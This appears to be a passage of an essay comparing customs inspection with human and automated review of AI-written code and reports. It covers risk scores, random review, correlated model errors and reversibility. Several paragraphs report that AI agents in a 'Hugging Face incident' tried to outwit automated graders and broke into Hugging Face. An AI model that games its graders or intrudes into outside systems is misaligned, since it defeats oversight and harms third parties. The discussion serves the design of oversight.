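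The strong score also gives reviewers a better reason to stop. After they have checked everything it flags, 40 defects remain among 9,544 outputs, so finding each one would take about 239 more reviews. At $20 per review, that is almost $4,800 per defect, so checking the rest is worthwhile only if a missed defect costs more than that on average. With the customs rates, 94 defects remain and finding each would take 103 reviews, hardly more than at the start. Reviewers who stop there do so because they have run out of time, since the score gives them little evidence that the rest is safe.

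Real reviewers miss defects, especially when defects are rare. They may catch a larger share when they review outputs chosen by the strong score, because 13 percent of those outputs are defective, compared with 1 percent of a random selection.

### What AI work has in common with cargo

RADAR has reviewed up to 25,000 code changes a day at Meta, a volume comparable to the roughly 33,000 containers that reach US seaports daily. Severe faults are rare in the code changes, as threats are in containers, and neither Meta nor CBP has enough people to examine everything closely. This favours using a risk score, because a reviewer who works through the items in order of arrival will spend nearly all day on harmless ones.

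Customs usually finds out what a container holds only by inspecting it. Failures in AI-written code are often noticed without a review, as when a change crashes a website. A company can then use the failure to improve its risk score, so the customs record is too pessimistic a guide for such code. But a security hole can stay hidden for years, and a mistaken conclusion in an AI-written report may never cause a visible failure. For that kind of work, a company needs some random reviews, just as customs needs some random inspections.

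A risk score may also rely on signals that AI has made worthless. Kostakos (2026) argues in *Ignore the Writing* that reviewers of academic papers used to treat clear, thorough writing as a sign of careful research, which worked reasonably well while good writing took effort. Because AI can now produce such writing on demand, Kostakos wants reviewers to mostly ignore it. Customs has long had the same problem with tidy paperwork.

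Some inputs to Meta's 2024 score could lose value for a similar reason. One is the author's experience, which helps distinguish one person's changes from another's. If a single model writes most of the code, that input will be much the same for most changes. An old score may therefore become less accurate as AI takes over more of the work, even if the work gets no worse.

Most faulty AI output is easier to find than smuggled drugs because it isn't deliberately hidden. But OpenAI found that the models in the Hugging Face incident had tried to outwit the automated graders that scored their work, though there was little evidence that they had tried to fool human reviewers. Training had sometimes rewarded them for getting around obstacles in unintended ways. This favours having people check some of the work that automated reviewers approve, because a model in training gets far more practice against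 an automated grader than against a person.

### When one model makes the same mistake everywhere

Containers come from thousands of unrelated companies, so officers usually learn little about most other containers from one seizure. Outputs from one AI model, however, can share a fault. Suppose that all 100 defects in the example are the same mistake, such as a wrong formula for sales tax. A random review of 363 outputs has a 97 percent chance of including at least one of them. The reviewer who finds it can then search all 10,000 outputs for the same formula and correct the rest. Random review is therefore much more useful when the model repeats a mistake than when each defect is different.

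A risk score becomes less dependable in the same situation. It may flag all 100 cases or miss all 100, depending on whether it detects the wrong formula. So a score that catches 60 percent of defects on average can do much better or much worse on any particular batch.

The danger is greater when the score comes from a similar model, which may have the same knowledge gaps. Anthropic tested its automated reviewer on past incidents at claude.ai, its public website, and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them before they reached users. This is useful because those bugs had got past Anthropic's existing checks. But Anthropic attributes the mistakes to its engineers, so the test is weaker evidence of how well Claude spots errors in code that Claude wrote.

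Research on academic peer review gives some indirect evidence. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) compared AI and human reviews of papers in *Nature* and related journals, with the help of 45 scientists. Pairs of AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 percent of the time, versus 3.4 percent for pairs of human reviewers. Reviewers who notice the same things presumably also miss the same things, so a second AI reviewer probably adds less than a second person would.

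The same study gives a reason to use AI reviewers alongside people: 81.8 percent of the points that only an AI raised were correct. According to *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), 53.9 percent of participants in a trial at AAAI, a large AI conference, found the AI reviews useful, while 49.4 percent thought the reviews missed points that a human would probably have caught.

### Reading everything and undoing mistakes

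Looking inside a container is slow and expensive, but software can read every word of AI-produced work and can often run the code to see whether it works. This is the strongest reason not to copy the customs model too closely. A company that can afford to have software read everything doesn't need to use the author's record and the size of the change to decide what the software reads, though it still has to decide what people read.

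Machine reading takes computing power, and close reading can become expensive. OpenAI said that monitoring everything Astra does with tools for outside customers had a "significant compute cost". The independent research group METR (2026) estimated that it spent about $400,000 in computing credits on its investigation of the Hugging Face incident, including its experiments, though an investigation is much more thorough than routine monitoring.

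A machine that reads everything will also miss some defects, so combining it with the score helps most when the two miss different ones. If the machine catches a third of the 100 defects in the example, 67 remain. If the strong score flags 60 percent of those, reviewers find another 40, for a total of 73. But if the machine catches only defects that the score would have flagged anyway, the total is still 60.

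People can also undo many errors in AI-produced work. Meta releases changes in stages, watches for problems and can quickly restore the earlier version. CBP can't recall a load of cocaine after it leaves the port. Mistakes that engineers can reverse in an hour are more like unpaid customs duties than smuggled weapons, and a company can reasonably let more of them through to save reviewers' time.

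This argument fails for actions with effects outside the company. OpenAI could stop its agents after they had broken into Hugging Face, but it couldn't undo the break-in. The same is true of leaking personal data, deleting records that have no backup and sending money to a stranger. Reversal also requires someone to notice the problem, so it offers little protection against a flaw that causes no obvious failure.

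### Work that still goes to people

RADAR always leaves certain kinds of changes to human reviewers, even when their risk scores are low. These include changes to code that Meta publishes for others to use and changes covered by US rules on company accounts. AI tasks that have caused incidents can permanently lose automatic approval. Meta also excludes AI tasks with words such as "test" in their names, so that AI doesn't alter code-testing systems without human oversight. A bad change to a test could let many later faults through, much as a bad rule in ATS could affect every shipment it scores.

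He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes may go in without human review, set targets for how much people review and how thoroughly, and keep track of the code that nobody reads any more. At the company they studied, human review became thinner as the number of changes grew, but the main measure of success, merged changes, reflected only the rise in output. Requiring a person to approve certain work won't prevent this if a busy reviewer can approve it with a click.

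Adams and colleagues point out another drawback of automated review, which has no close parallel in a port. Engineers learn how a system works by reading each other's changes, and automated review can reduce that learning. The researchers found the trade-off favourable so far, because the changes RADAR handles differ from those people usually review, but they warned that this could change as automation spreads. An engineer who has read little of the code may find it harder to judge the changes that still go to people because they score as risky.
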